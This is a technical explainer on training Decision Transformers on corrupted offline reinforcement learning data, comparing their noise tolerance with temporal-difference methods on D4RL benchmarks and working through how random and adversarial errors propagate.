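# Training Decision Transformers on corrupted data: why they tolerate noise and how they are defended

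## Offline reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer

A Decision Transformer (DT) is a neural network that learns to control a system, such as a simulated robot, from recordings of earlier behaviour. It uses the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and predicts the next action from what came before, much as a language model predicts the next word. Chen, Lu and colleagues proposed it in *Decision Transformer* (2021) as a replacement for the dominant approach, which first estimates how much reward each situation will lead to. Real recordings contain errors from faulty sensors, human mistakes or deliberate tampering. Xu, Yang and colleagues found in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) that a DT often tolerates these errors better than the older methods do. The reason may depend on how each method uses the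 recorded numbers.

### Learning from a fixed record

Reinforcement learning is the study of how to choose actions over time to collect as much reward as possible. At each step the learner, or agent, observes a state (for a simulated robot, roughly the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an action (forces at those joints) and receives a number, the reward. The system then moves to the next state. The agent chooses actions using a policy, $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A trajectory is the record of one episode, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Many methods also use a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$.

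A reinforcement learning agent ordinarily alternates between acting and learning. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm must instead learn the best policy it can using only a dataset collected beforehand, with a "behaviour policy" that may be unknown. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of health care, where hospitals have treatment histories but no clinician would let a half-trained policy experiment on patients.

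A policy can only beat the recorded behaviour by acting differently, and the data contain little evidence about what would happen then. If every recorded driver braked at a certain bend, the dataset contains no evidence about accelerating there. Levine and colleagues describe this as answering "what if" questions and attribute the difficulty to distributional shift, which means that the network learns from one distribution of states and actions but has to work on another.

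The problem remains even if the dataset gives the optimal action for every state in it. Suppose a policy trained to imitate those actions errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the dataset. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can lead to an unfamiliar state, where the low error rate no longer applies and further mistakes follow. The bound would grow only as $H\epsilon$ if the learner could visit new states and obtain the optimal actions there. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.001, $H\epsilon$ is 1 and $H^2\epsilon$ is 1,000, which allows a mistake at every step.

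### Temporal-difference learning and its rivals

Most offline methods rely on value functions. The state value $V(s)$ is a policy's expected return from state $s$, and the action value $Q(s,a)$ is its expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in that state. With an accurate $Q$, an agent could act well by picking the action with the highest value.

One way to estimate a value is to wait until the episode ends and add up the rewards. This is the Monte Carlo method, and it needs the whole episode, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out in comparing the two. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton set out in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), needs only a single transition: a state $s$, the reward $r$ that followed and the next state $s'$. It moves the estimate $V(s)$ toward the target

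$$r + \gamma V(s').$$

Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the current value estimates are 8 for this state and 10 for the next. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which is 2 above the current estimate for this state. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises $V(s)$ from 8 to 8.2.

The 10 in that sum is an estimate from the same function that is being trained. Building a target from one's own estimates is usually called bootstrapping, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term in this sense. Bootstrapping allows learning from scattered transitions, without complete episodes, but it also passes any error in $V(s')$ into $V(s)$, shrunk only by the factor $\gamma$.

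Bootstrapping, which trains a value network on targets computed from its own estimates, causes problems offline when the dataset lacks some actions. A common target is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where the maximum runs over every possible next action, including ones the dataset never shows. The network has to extrapolate values for those actions, and the maximum tends to select the ones it overestimates. An agent with access to the environment would try the action, get less than it expected and revise the value, but an offline learner can't. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, called the result bootstrapping error and showed that it accumulates as the updates repeat.

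Three methods recur as points of comparison, and they deal with absent actions in different ways.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduces conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a penalty to the TD loss. The penalty lowers the estimated values of actions the current policy favours and raises those of actions recorded in the dataset. If the penalty is strong enough, the estimated value of the policy is a lower bound on its true value, so overestimated values no longer draw the policy towards unseen actions.

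*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates an unseen action during training. IQL fits $V(s)$ to an upper expectile of the recorded actions' values, a kind of average weighted toward the higher ones, and uses $r + \gamma V(s')$ as the target for $Q$. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose $Q$ exceeds $V$.

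Behaviour cloning (BC) uses neither values nor rewards. It trains a network by supervised learning to output the recorded action given the current state. This keeps the policy near the data, but the policy often cannot surpass the one that produced the data. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this limitation as undesirable when the data do not come from an expert.

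### How a Decision Transformer works

A DT is closer to behaviour cloning than to TD learning. Like behaviour cloning, it learns to reproduce recorded actions, but its input includes more than the current state, such as the total reward the episode earned from that point on.

Training begins by rewriting each trajectory. For every step $t$ of an episode that ends at step $T$, one computes the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from that step to the end:

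$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

Take a trajectory of three steps with rewards 1, 0 and 2. The first return-to-go is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, the second is 0 + 2 = 2, and the third is 2. There is no discounting. The rewritten trajectory puts return-to-go, state and action in that order at each step:

$$(3, s_1, a_1,\; 2, s_2, a_2,\; 2, s_3, a_3).$$

Chen and colleagues used returns-to-go instead of raw rewards so that they could steer the model by the future result they wanted, which a list of past rewards would not allow.

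Each of the nine entries becomes a token, the unit a transformer processes. A state may have dozens of dimensions and a return only one, so the model uses separate learned linear layers for returns, states and actions to map them to vectors of the same length, called embeddings. It then adds a learned vector for the timestep to each embedding, using the same vector for all three tokens in a timestep.

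The transformer then reads the most recent $K$ steps, or $3K$ tokens. Its self-attention layers let each position draw on information from earlier positions, weighted by how well their contents match, while a causal mask blocks later ones. Xu and colleagues used $K = 20$ and three transformer blocks, so their model acts on at most 60 tokens at a time. The model predicts $a_t$ from the output at the position of $s_t$, which has access to the current state, the current return-to-go and the earlier steps in the window, but not to $a_t$ itself.

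For continuous actions the loss is the squared distance between predicted and recorded action, averaged over the window:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \left\| \pi_\theta(\tau_{t-K+1:t-1}, R_t, s_t) - a_t \right\|^2\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\tau_{t-K+1:t-1}$ is the stretch of trajectory before step $t$. The recorded action $a_t$ is the label, the value the model must predict; everything else in the formula is input. No term contains the model's own estimate of a future value, so there is no bootstrapping. Rewards enter only through the returns-to-go, which are inputs. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting states and returns but did not find this necessary for good performance.

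At test time, there are no recorded future rewards to sum, so the user supplies a target return as the first return-to-go. For expert behaviour, the user might enter the highest return thought possible. The model outputs an action, the environment gives a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target. In the small example, if the user sets a target of 3 and the first reward is 1, the next target is 2, which matches the training sequence. If the first reward is 0, the target stays at 3, with one fewer step in which to earn it.

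When Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range, the returns their agents obtained correlated highly with the target, and on some tasks the two almost matched. On the Atari game Seaquest, agents given a target higher than any return in the training data sometimes exceeded the best recorded return.

The Decision Transformer paper tested whether DT does more than copy the best episodes by comparing it with behaviour cloning on only the top 10% of the data, ranked by return. With plentiful data, the two performed about equally. Across eight control datasets, the filtered clone averaged 56.7 and DT 56.1, on a scale where 100 is expert level. With scarce data, DT did much better. On the game Breakout, using 1% of the available recordings, DT scored 267.5 and the filtered clone 28.5, on a scale where 100 is a professional player. Filtering discards nine tenths of an already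 small dataset, whereas DT trains on all of it and uses the return to tell good behaviour from bad.

On clean data, DT's record against TD learning is more mixed than the average scores suggest. Over nine locomotion datasets, Chen and colleagues reported an average of 74.7 for DT, 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for behaviour cloning, though they took the CQL figures from its original paper rather than rerunning it. Kostrikov and colleagues found that methods that imitate without repeated value updates, a group in which they include DT, did very poorly on maze tasks that require "stitching", which means joining useful pieces of several mediocre trajectories into one good one. TD learning can do this because the value of a state carries over from one trajectory to another that passes through it.

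### The test tasks and their scores

Nearly all the experiments on corrupted data use D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues introduced in 2020. Each dataset comes with a simulator, because the reliable way to score a new policy is to run it. Three groups of D4RL tasks are relevant to this report.

The MuJoCo locomotion tasks, named after the physics simulator they run in, require simple jointed bodies (halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d) to move forward. The usual dataset, "medium-replay", holds everything an online learning agent experienced from its first attempts until it reached a middling level of skill. In Kitchen, a simulated robot arm with nine degrees of freedom operates a microwave, a kettle, cabinets and other objects. Its data come from human demonstrations. In kitchen-complete the demonstrator performs all the desired subtasks in order, in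 kitchen-partial only some trajectories solve the whole task, and in kitchen-mixed none does, so the policy has to stitch together parts of different trajectories. In Adroit, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom opens a door, hammers a nail or relocates a ball. The corruption experiments use recordings of an expert policy for these tasks.

Raw returns differ enormously between tasks, so D4RL converts them to a normalized score:

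$$100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

Returns are normalized so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. *Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the two reference returns for halfcheetah as −280.18 and 12,135. Fu and colleagues' behaviour cloning on halfcheetah's "medium" dataset earned a return of 4,196.4, or a score of 36.1. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100; cloning the expert hammer data gave 125.6.

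"Expert" means different things in different groups of tasks, so averages across groups need to be interpreted with care. In MuJoCo it is an agent trained online with a standard algorithm, in Adroit it is a policy that started from human demonstrations and improved by reinforcement learning, and in Kitchen it is an estimate of the highest possible score. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmark does not explore randomness in the environment in depth, although such randomness is common in finance and health care.

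To study scarce data, Xu and colleagues kept a random 10% of the trajectories in each MuJoCo dataset and 1% in each Adroit dataset. They kept all of the Kitchen data because they considered it already small.

| Dataset | Share kept | Trajectories | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah, medium-replay | 10% | 20 | 20,000 |
| hopper, medium-replay | 10% | 204 | 32,921 |
| walker2d, medium-replay | 10% | 109 | 27,937 |
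| kitchen-complete | all | 19 | 3,680 |
| kitchen-partial | all | 613 | 136,950 |
| kitchen-mixed | all | 613 | 136,950 |
| door, hammer, relocate (Adroit expert) | 1% | 50 each | 10,000 each |

The "limited data" datasets therefore vary widely in size. Kitchen-complete has fewer than 4,000 transitions, while the other two Kitchen datasets are several times larger than any of the reduced MuJoCo sets. The number of trajectories can also be a poor guide to size, since halfcheetah's 20 trajectories run to 1,000 steps each, while hopper's 204 average about 160. Xu and colleagues trained each method with four random seeds, ran each resulting policy for ten episodes in the simulator, and reported the average scores.

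## What counts as corrupted training data

A corrupted entry is a recorded state, action or reward that differs from what occurred. The D4RL datasets come from simulators and their entries are accurate, so researchers who want to study errors have to add them. After the robot has moved and the simulator has computed the next state and the reward, a program alters some of the stored numbers. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also assumes, for policies that keep learning after offline training, that the agent's interaction with the environment stays clean and errors enter during storage.

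The usual method for adding such errors comes from *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). Xu and colleagues adopted it with few changes. Jiawei Xu and Rui Yang led both papers, and each paper proposes a defence and tests it on data corrupted this way.

### Random errors

Two numbers control the damage. The corruption rate $c$ is the share of entries altered, and the corruption scale $\epsilon$ is the size of the alteration. From $N$ trajectories of $T$ steps, the program picks $c \cdot N \cdot T$ states at random and changes each one to

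$$\hat{s} = s + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{std}(s), \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-\epsilon, \epsilon]^{d_s}.$$

Here $d_s$ is the number of dimensions in a state, $\mathrm{std}(s)$ is the standard deviation of each dimension across the dataset, and $\lambda$ holds a separate random number for each dimension. The same formula applies to actions, with $a$ in place of $s$. The usual settings are $c = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 1$.

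Suppose a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.4 radians and a true value of 0.1. At $\epsilon = 1$, the altered value is drawn uniformly between −0.3 and 0.5, so the largest possible error is one standard deviation and the average error is half that. Most altered values still look plausible individually, but every dimension of the chosen state is altered at once.

Rewards follow a different formula:

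$$\hat{r} \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-30\epsilon, 30\epsilon].$$

The randomly drawn value replaces the true reward entirely. It can be anything from −30 to 30, which is a wide range for these tasks. The halfcheetah expert, for example, earns about 12 per step.

Yang and colleagues chose the factor of 30 because offline methods tended to withstand small random reward errors, as earlier work had also found, but failed under large ones. Averaging probably explains part of this. The draws centre on zero, so at a corruption rate of 30% the average recorded reward for any state and action is 0.7 times the true one. Multiplying every reward by 0.7 doesn't change which policy is best, so a method that averages over enough data should still rank policies correctly. The harm has to come from the scatter around the average, which grows with the range of the draws and averages out less in a small dataset.

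The factor makes corruption hard to compare across elements, since $\epsilon = 1$ means a modest shift for a state but a very large one for a reward. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, altered states and actions return to their true values, but altered rewards approach zero and their original values are lost, so lowering $\epsilon$ does not simply reduce the corruption of rewards.

Some experiments corrupt all three elements. If they corrupt a separate random 30% of steps for each element, about 66% of steps ($1 - 0.7^3$) contain at least one wrong entry.

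### Errors chosen to do harm

Adversarial corruption keeps the rate and, for states and actions, the bounds, but replaces the random draw with a search. Xu and colleagues first train an IQL agent on the clean data, which gives them a value function $Q_p$. They pick entries at random as before, and then look within the permitted range for the replacement with the lowest value:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{|\tilde{s} - s| \le \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{std}(s)} Q_p(\tilde{s}, a), \qquad \hat{a} = \arg\min_{|\tilde{a} - a| \le \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{std}(a)} Q_p(s, \tilde{a}).$$

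The attack uses projected gradient descent. It starts from a shift within the bounds and takes 100 steps of size 0.01 in the direction that lowers $Q_p$. After each step, it clips any dimension that has left the range. When the attack changes an action, $Q_p$ rates the new action as poor in that state, but the dataset still pairs it with the reward and next state that the original, better action produced. When the attack changes a state, $Q_p$ rates the recorded action as poor in the new state.

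For rewards the attack needs no search:

$$\hat{r} = -\epsilon \times r.$$

At $\epsilon = 1$, adversarial corruption turns a reward of 4 into −4. This error is systematic, but it is often smaller than the error from a random draw between −30 and 30. When 30% of rewards are flipped, the average recorded reward is $0.7r - 0.3r = 0.4r$, which again leaves the ranking of policies intact. Adversarial corruption can therefore be milder than random corruption. In Xu and colleagues' tests, DT averaged 54.7 with flipped rewards and 50.9 with random ones.

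These attacks are also weaker than the worst case for states and actions. The attacker doesn't choose which entries to alter, and the search lowers the value of single entries rather than the performance of the finished policy. Both papers take the value function from a TD method (Yang and colleagues used EDAC, which trains several value networks, and averaged their outputs). The procedure isn't designed to mislead a DT in particular, so an attacker who optimised against one directly might do more damage. However, the procedure lets the attacker train on the complete clean dataset, which few real attackers would have.

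### Transitions and trajectories

A dataset can store the same episode in two ways, and the choice changes what "30% of states" means. The code repository of OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks and datasets, offers both. For an episode of four transitions through states $s_0$ to $s_4$, the default layout has one array for states, $(s_0, s_1, s_2, s_3)$, and another for next states, $(s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4)$. The two arrays hold eight entries for five states, because $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ each appear twice. The compact layout stores each state once in a single array.

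Yang and colleagues work with separate transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, so they can corrupt $s$ in one transition without changing the copy of that state stored as $s'$ in the previous transition. They therefore treat states, actions, rewards and next states as four elements that can be corrupted. They call corruption of next states "dynamics" corruption because a wrong next state misrepresents how the environment responds to an action.

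Xu and colleagues store trajectories, in which each state appears once. For TD methods, they split the trajectories into transitions after corrupting them, so a wrong $s_t$ appears both as the next state of one transition and as the state of the following one. With 30% of states wrong, about 51% of transitions ($1 - 0.7^2$) contain at least one wrong state. If the dataset instead stores transitions, with each next state as a separate entry, a 30% attack on states alone damages 30% of transitions and leaves every next state correct.

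The convention matters for comparisons because methods don't all use the same entries. Behaviour cloning doesn't use rewards or next states. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it scored 59.9 under both reward and dynamics corruption on halfcheetah data that mixes medium and expert behaviour, and its two scores were also identical on hopper and walker2d. A DT has no input for a separate next state either. If the next states were corrupted but the states were correct, the DT would train on clean data while TD methods trained on errors, so the comparison wouldn't measure the DT's tolerance.

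Trajectory storage removes that exemption, but it also makes state corruption harsher for TD methods than it was in the benchmark Yang and colleagues used to develop their own defence, Robust IQL (RIQL). RIQL's scores under "30% state corruption" in the two papers therefore reflect different amounts of damage, and the datasets also differ in size. Some of DT's advantage under state corruption may come from this choice of storage. The choice is still defensible, because a faulty sensor produces one wrong reading, and any program that later builds transitions from the log will copy that reading into both transitions that contain it. Independent errors would arise if something damaged the file after the states had been duplicated. If the rows were still in order, comparing the two copies of each state would expose every such error.

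### Problems that resemble corruption

Poor behaviour is different from corruption, though the two are easily confused because both can make a dataset worse. The medium-replay datasets accurately record the robot's clumsy early attempts and what happened as a result, which is useful to a method that learns from consequences.

Noise in the actions can even be necessary. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, varied the noise in an expert's actions while it collected data for a simulated arm that moves a cube. When they removed the noise, success fell from 99% to 6%. They attribute the drop to the noiseless expert visiting too few states. The methods they tested learn to reach specified goals, so the numbers may not carry over to DT, but the result shows that noisy actions are not harmful by definition.

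Randomness in the environment is harder to distinguish from corruption by looking at the data. One of the *OGBench* mazes has teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. Two accurate records can therefore show the same state and action with different next states, just as a correct record and a corrupted one can. The teleporters will still be random when the policy is used, so a good policy has to keep away from them. But it should ignore recording errors, because they won't recur in a clean environment.

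A missing entry differs from a wrong one because the location of the gap can be available to the learner. Xu and colleagues include DeFog, a DT variant designed for dropped frames, among their baselines. But missing data becomes corrupted data when software fills the gaps with zeros, or with the last value received, and keeps no record of having done so.

Noise at test time affects a policy after training. Even if the training data are perfect, the policy receives a wrong reading and acts on it, and its action changes what happens next. In the standard corruption tests, by contrast, the training data contain errors and the simulator used for scoring is clean. Xu and colleagues define test-time noise separately and also run some experiments with both corrupted training data and test-time noise.

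Finally, in game-playing research, "adversarial" refers to an opponent who makes moves. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) gives a small example. One opening action can yield 15, but against the best reply it does so only 10% of the time and otherwise yields at most 5, for an expected payoff of 6. The other actions always yield 8. An episode that earned 15 could still lead a DT to choose the worse opening, because the return reflects luck or a weak opponent. Correcting the dataset wouldn't prevent this, since the episode is recorded accurately.

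### Hard cases

If a robot should turn a door handle clockwise but turns it anticlockwise, a log entry that records "anticlockwise" is clean, even though the decision was bad. If the robot turns the handle clockwise and the door opens, but the log records "anticlockwise", the entry is corrupted. Both entries would harm behaviour cloning in much the same way, because each labels the state with the wrong action. A method that uses rewards may be able to distinguish them. In the clean entry, the door stays closed, which is evidence against the wrong action. In the corrupted entry, the wrong action is credited with opening the door.

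Whether a logged action is corrupted depends on how "action" is defined. Suppose a controller commands a force of 5 and a worn motor delivers 3. A log entry of 5 is wrong if the action is the force delivered, but correct if the action is the command, in which case the worn motor is part of the environment.

A delayed sensor raises the same difficulty for states. Suppose the reading stored at step $t$ is really the state at step $t-1$. By the definition above, the entry is corrupted, because the reading is paired with an action taken in a different state. But if the policy that collected the data also received its readings late, the log contains exactly the readings that policy acted on. If the deployed policy will face the same delay, correcting the log would train it on information it won't have. The delay counts as corruption when it affects the recording but not the control loop.

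A delay would cause very different errors from those in the benchmark. It would affect nearly every step instead of 30% of them, the errors would be small when the robot moves slowly and large when it moves fast, and errors in neighbouring entries would be related. So a model's tolerance of independent uniform noise is only weak evidence about whether it would tolerate a delay.

In *Drift Q-Learning*, Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues (2026) propose a value-based offline method and report that it is robust to "random-action corruption". On two OGBench tasks, moving a cube and steering a four-legged robot through a maze, they replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of actions with uniformly random ones. Whether this is corruption as defined here depends on whether the robot carried out the random actions or they were only recorded in place of the real ones.

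Houssaini and colleagues don't make clear whether the robot executed the corrupted actions or the recorded actions were changed afterwards. They say that they modified the benchmark's "official data collection rule", which suggests that the robot executed them. That rule runs an imperfect expert in the simulator and records the results. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) reports that the rule already adds noise to the expert's actions during collection, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in most of the maze datasets. A change to the rule would most naturally change what the robot does. But Houssaini and colleagues also write of replacing "collected" actions, which could mean editing the file afterwards.

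The random actions were probably executed in the environment, so the states and rewards in the dataset followed from them. If so, the dataset contains poor but correctly recorded behaviour, and the results can't be compared with those for a 30% action-corruption rate. If the random actions were only written into the dataset afterwards, this would be a severe form of action corruption, because a uniformly drawn action keeps nothing of the original. In either case, the baselines include no Decision Transformer, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about how well one performs on such data.

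## How one wrong entry spreads through each kind of training

Temporal-difference (TD) learning and Decision Transformers (DTs) use the same record differently, so a wrong entry affects them differently. TD learning computes its targets from rewards and next states, so an error in either can distort a value estimate and then spread to the values of earlier states. A DT's only training targets are the recorded actions, so a wrong state or reward affects its inputs but not its targets.

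### A wrong state in temporal-difference learning

Suppose the file holds $\hat{s}_t$ where the true state was $s_t$. Splitting the trajectory into transitions puts the wrong state in two of them:

$$(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, \hat{s}_t) \quad \text{and} \quad (\hat{s}_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The transition that starts from $\hat{s}_t$ pairs a correct target, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, with the wrong state. The transition that ends at $\hat{s}_t$ starts from the correct state, but its target is wrong because it contains $V(\hat{s}_t)$. If $V$ is 100 at the true state and 40 at the wrong one, this target is 59.4 too low with $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Yang and colleagues used. Xu and colleagues attribute the large losses of TD methods under state corruption to this dependence on the next state.

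The rest of the data determines how much of the 59.4 error ends up in the learned value. A value network roughly averages the targets of similar states and actions, so if nine similar transitions have correct targets, the estimate moves by about 6. If there are no similar transitions, the network may fit the whole error.

Bootstrapping then carries the remaining error back through the episode, multiplying it by $\gamma$ at each step. At $\gamma = 0.99$ an error halves about every 69 steps, so an isolated error late in a 1,000-step episode hardly affects the start. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) derives the same exponential shrinkage for an error at the end of a simulated rollout.

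However, errors that enter at many steps can add up. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) shows that if each bootstrapped update adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, a chain of $D$ updates produces an error of at most $D\epsilon$. Discounting also caps the total at $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\epsilon$ here. Both are worst cases, since errors of opposite sign cancel.

Errors can build up even when the data is clean. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that sums several recorded rewards before adding an estimate, and concluded that errors build up over long horizons. Tuning the ordinary version did not solve the problem. The bootstrapping error that Kumar and colleagues described also arises on clean data, from actions the dataset lacks. A corrupted next state adds another source of error to the same process.

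### Heavy-tailed targets

Yang and colleagues found that some, but not all, corruption makes TD targets heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values turn up much more often than in a normal distribution. They trained implicit Q-learning (IQL) for 3 million steps on hopper and walker2d data, then measured the kurtosis of the targets $r + \gamma V(s')$ using 2,048 samples. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution.

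Corrupted rewards barely changed the distribution of targets, while corrupted next states gave it long tails and a much higher kurtosis. Heavier tails generally went with lower returns. On hopper, for example, IQL scored 69.7 with random errors in the rewards and 1.3 with random errors in the next states.

The sizes of the possible errors help explain the difference. A halfcheetah running at expert speed earns about 12 per step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ its state is worth about 1,200 when many steps remain. Replacing one reward with a draw between −30 and 30 moves a target by at most 42. A wrong next state replaces the whole estimate of 1,200, and the network may never have learned a sensible value for a state that no real robot would reach. The usual squared loss makes this worse because a target ten times further off produces a gradient ten times as large. Robust IQL (RIQL) uses a loss that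 limits the gradient.

IQL's standard implementation can also turn such errors into a collapse in the value estimates. It trains two $Q$ networks and uses the lower of their estimates, which normally guards against overestimation. With heavy-tailed targets, the two estimates differ more, so the lower one falls further below the truth. That lowers $V$, which lowers the next round of targets, and Yang and colleagues saw the values diverge downwards. A version with a single $Q$ network did better under next-state corruption but worse under most other kinds.

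These measurements come from data stored as transitions. With data stored as trajectories, corrupting states should produce similar tails, because it also corrupts next states, but the experiment didn't test that. Corruption also causes problems outside the targets. On halfcheetah, IQL scored 21.4 with wrong states and correct next states, and 36.7 with correct states and wrong next states.

Yang and colleagues also proved a bound on how much return IQL loses to corruption. Its corruption term grows with $\sqrt{\zeta/N}$, where $N$ is the number of transitions and $\zeta$ is the total damage across them. The term shrinks as the dataset grows only if total damage grows more slowly than the data. At a fixed corruption rate of 30%, total damage grows in proportion to the data, so the term does not shrink. The proof also assumes a correct value function, so it does not account for errors that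 spread through bootstrapping.

The RIQL paper gives a separate argument that RIQL's loss can recover the right values from heavy-tailed targets, but it assumes that the errors in the targets average to zero. When random noise is added to next states, the target errors may not average to zero, even though the noise does. If a hopping robot is balanced, a tilt in either direction lowers its value, so random shifts lower the average target, and more data would not remove that bias.

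Heavy tails can also appear in the policy. He and colleagues took 5,000 samples from policies trained on hopper data and found that corruption affected the policy's tails more than the targets' tails. The policy's kurtosis was about 0.3 on clean data and much higher after corruption, especially reward corruption. (Kurtosis as they define it can't be below 1, so the figure is presumably the excess over a normal distribution's 3.) Reward errors can therefore affect the policy without changing the shape of the targets' distribution much. The effect on offline scores is probably limited, since the tests use only the policy's most probable action.

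### Wrong actions and rewards in temporal-difference learning

The damage from a wrong action is more local. The target for the transition $(s_t, \hat{a}_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$ is correct for the action the robot really took, so $Q$ learns that action's value but assigns it to $\hat{a}_t$. In IQL, $V(s_t)$ summarises the values of the recorded actions, so it stays roughly correct, and little error passes to earlier states.

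EDAC, a TD method with many value networks, fits this account. In Yang and colleagues' tests on hopper, it scored 100.8 with random action errors, 2.6 with reward errors and 0.8 with wrong next states. EDAC doesn't copy recorded actions, so a slightly wrong one does little harm. Its score fell to 25.7 when the attack instead chose actions with low values. The dataset then paired bad actions with the results of good ones, and a policy trained to choose high-value actions will tend to pick them. IQL is also vulnerable because its policy imitates recorded actions. If a wrong action replaces a good one, IQL copies the wrong action with extra weight.

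A wrong reward directly corrupts one target, and the error then spreads back to earlier values, multiplied by $\gamma$ at each step. Very large reward outliers can make TD learning fail even when the states are correct. *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) simulated rewards with a finite mean but infinite variance. Ordinary TD learning often failed badly, while a version that clipped extreme updates performed well on the same data. The corruption benchmark is less extreme because its random rewards stay between −30 and 30.

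### The same entries in a Decision Transformer

With a window of 20 steps, a wrong state $\hat{s}_t$ can affect 20 predictions. It is the current state when the model predicts $a_t$, and part of the history when it predicts the next 19 actions. The error can teach the model a poor link between states and actions, but the target action is correct in all 20 cases.

A DT can't avoid the wrong states either, so any tolerance has to come from learning well despite them. At a corruption rate of 30%, a full window contains six wrong states on average, and fewer than one window in 1,000 has none.

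As a simple example of the harm, suppose the best action is proportional to one sensor reading. At the usual settings, random corruption adds noise with a tenth of the reading's variance, so a straight line fitted to the corrupted data would have a slope of 1/1.1, or 91% of the true one. The policy would react a little too weakly. More data would not correct this, because the added readings would be noisy too. Real policies aren't straight lines, and a small error may have a large effect when a robot is about to fall.

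A wrong action is both a label and, for up to 19 later predictions, part of the history. As a label, it pulls the model's output directly towards the wrong value. Random action errors average to zero, so enough similar examples can cancel them. Adversarial errors all push towards actions with low estimated value, so averaging does not remove their effect. In Xu and colleagues' tests, DT's average score is lowest under action corruption, whether random or adversarial.

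A wrong reward is never a label in a plain DT, but it changes more inputs than any other error. The earlier trajectory had rewards 1, 0 and 2 and returns-to-go 3, 2 and 2. If the file records the middle reward as −20, the returns-to-go become −17, −18 and 2. Every return-to-go up to and including the wrong step shifts by the same amount. In a 1,000-step episode, an error at step 800 shifts 800 inputs, and no discount factor shrinks the change. A reward error therefore reaches further back in a DT than in TD learning, but it only changes the returns-to-go that describe the behaviour the model learns to copy.

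A DT trains without bootstrapping, but its mistakes can still compound once it is in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this can happen even if the DT predicts the recorded actions well.

### How much noise random rewards add

A uniform draw between −30 and 30 has a standard deviation of $60/\sqrt{12}$, or 17.3, and a variance of 300. If 300 of an episode's 1,000 rewards are replaced with such draws, their variances add up to 90,000, so the noise in the full return has a standard deviation of about 300. The expected return, like the average reward, falls to 70% of its true value.

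The number of replaced rewards also varies between episodes, which adds a little more noise. For a robot that earns a reward of 4 per step, the standard deviation rises from 300 to about 306.

With $n$ steps left in an episode, the noise in a return-to-go is about $9.5\sqrt{n}$, so it falls from 300 at the start of a 1,000-step episode to 30 when ten steps remain. Shorter episodes start with less noise, about 120 in the reduced hopper data and about 150 in the reduced walker2d data, where episodes average about 260 steps.

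A single TD target is much less noisy than a full return. Its one reward has a 30% chance of being a random draw with variance 300, which adds noise with a variance of 90 and a standard deviation of 9.5. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a full return can be noisy and that one-step TD learning reduces the noise by replacing the remaining rewards with a predicted value. On this measure alone, TD learning should cope better with random rewards than a method that relies on full returns.

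### What each method has to tell apart

The effect of noise depends on its size relative to the differences a method needs to detect. A DT uses the return-to-go to separate good behaviour from bad, and the gap in return-to-go between the two can be very large. The table compares an episode with a true reward of 4 per step to one with a true reward of 1 per step.

| Steps left | True gap in return-to-go | Expected gap after corruption | Noise in the gap (standard deviation) |
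|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,100 | 424 |
| 100 | 300 | 210 | 134 |
| 10 | 30 | 21 | 42 |

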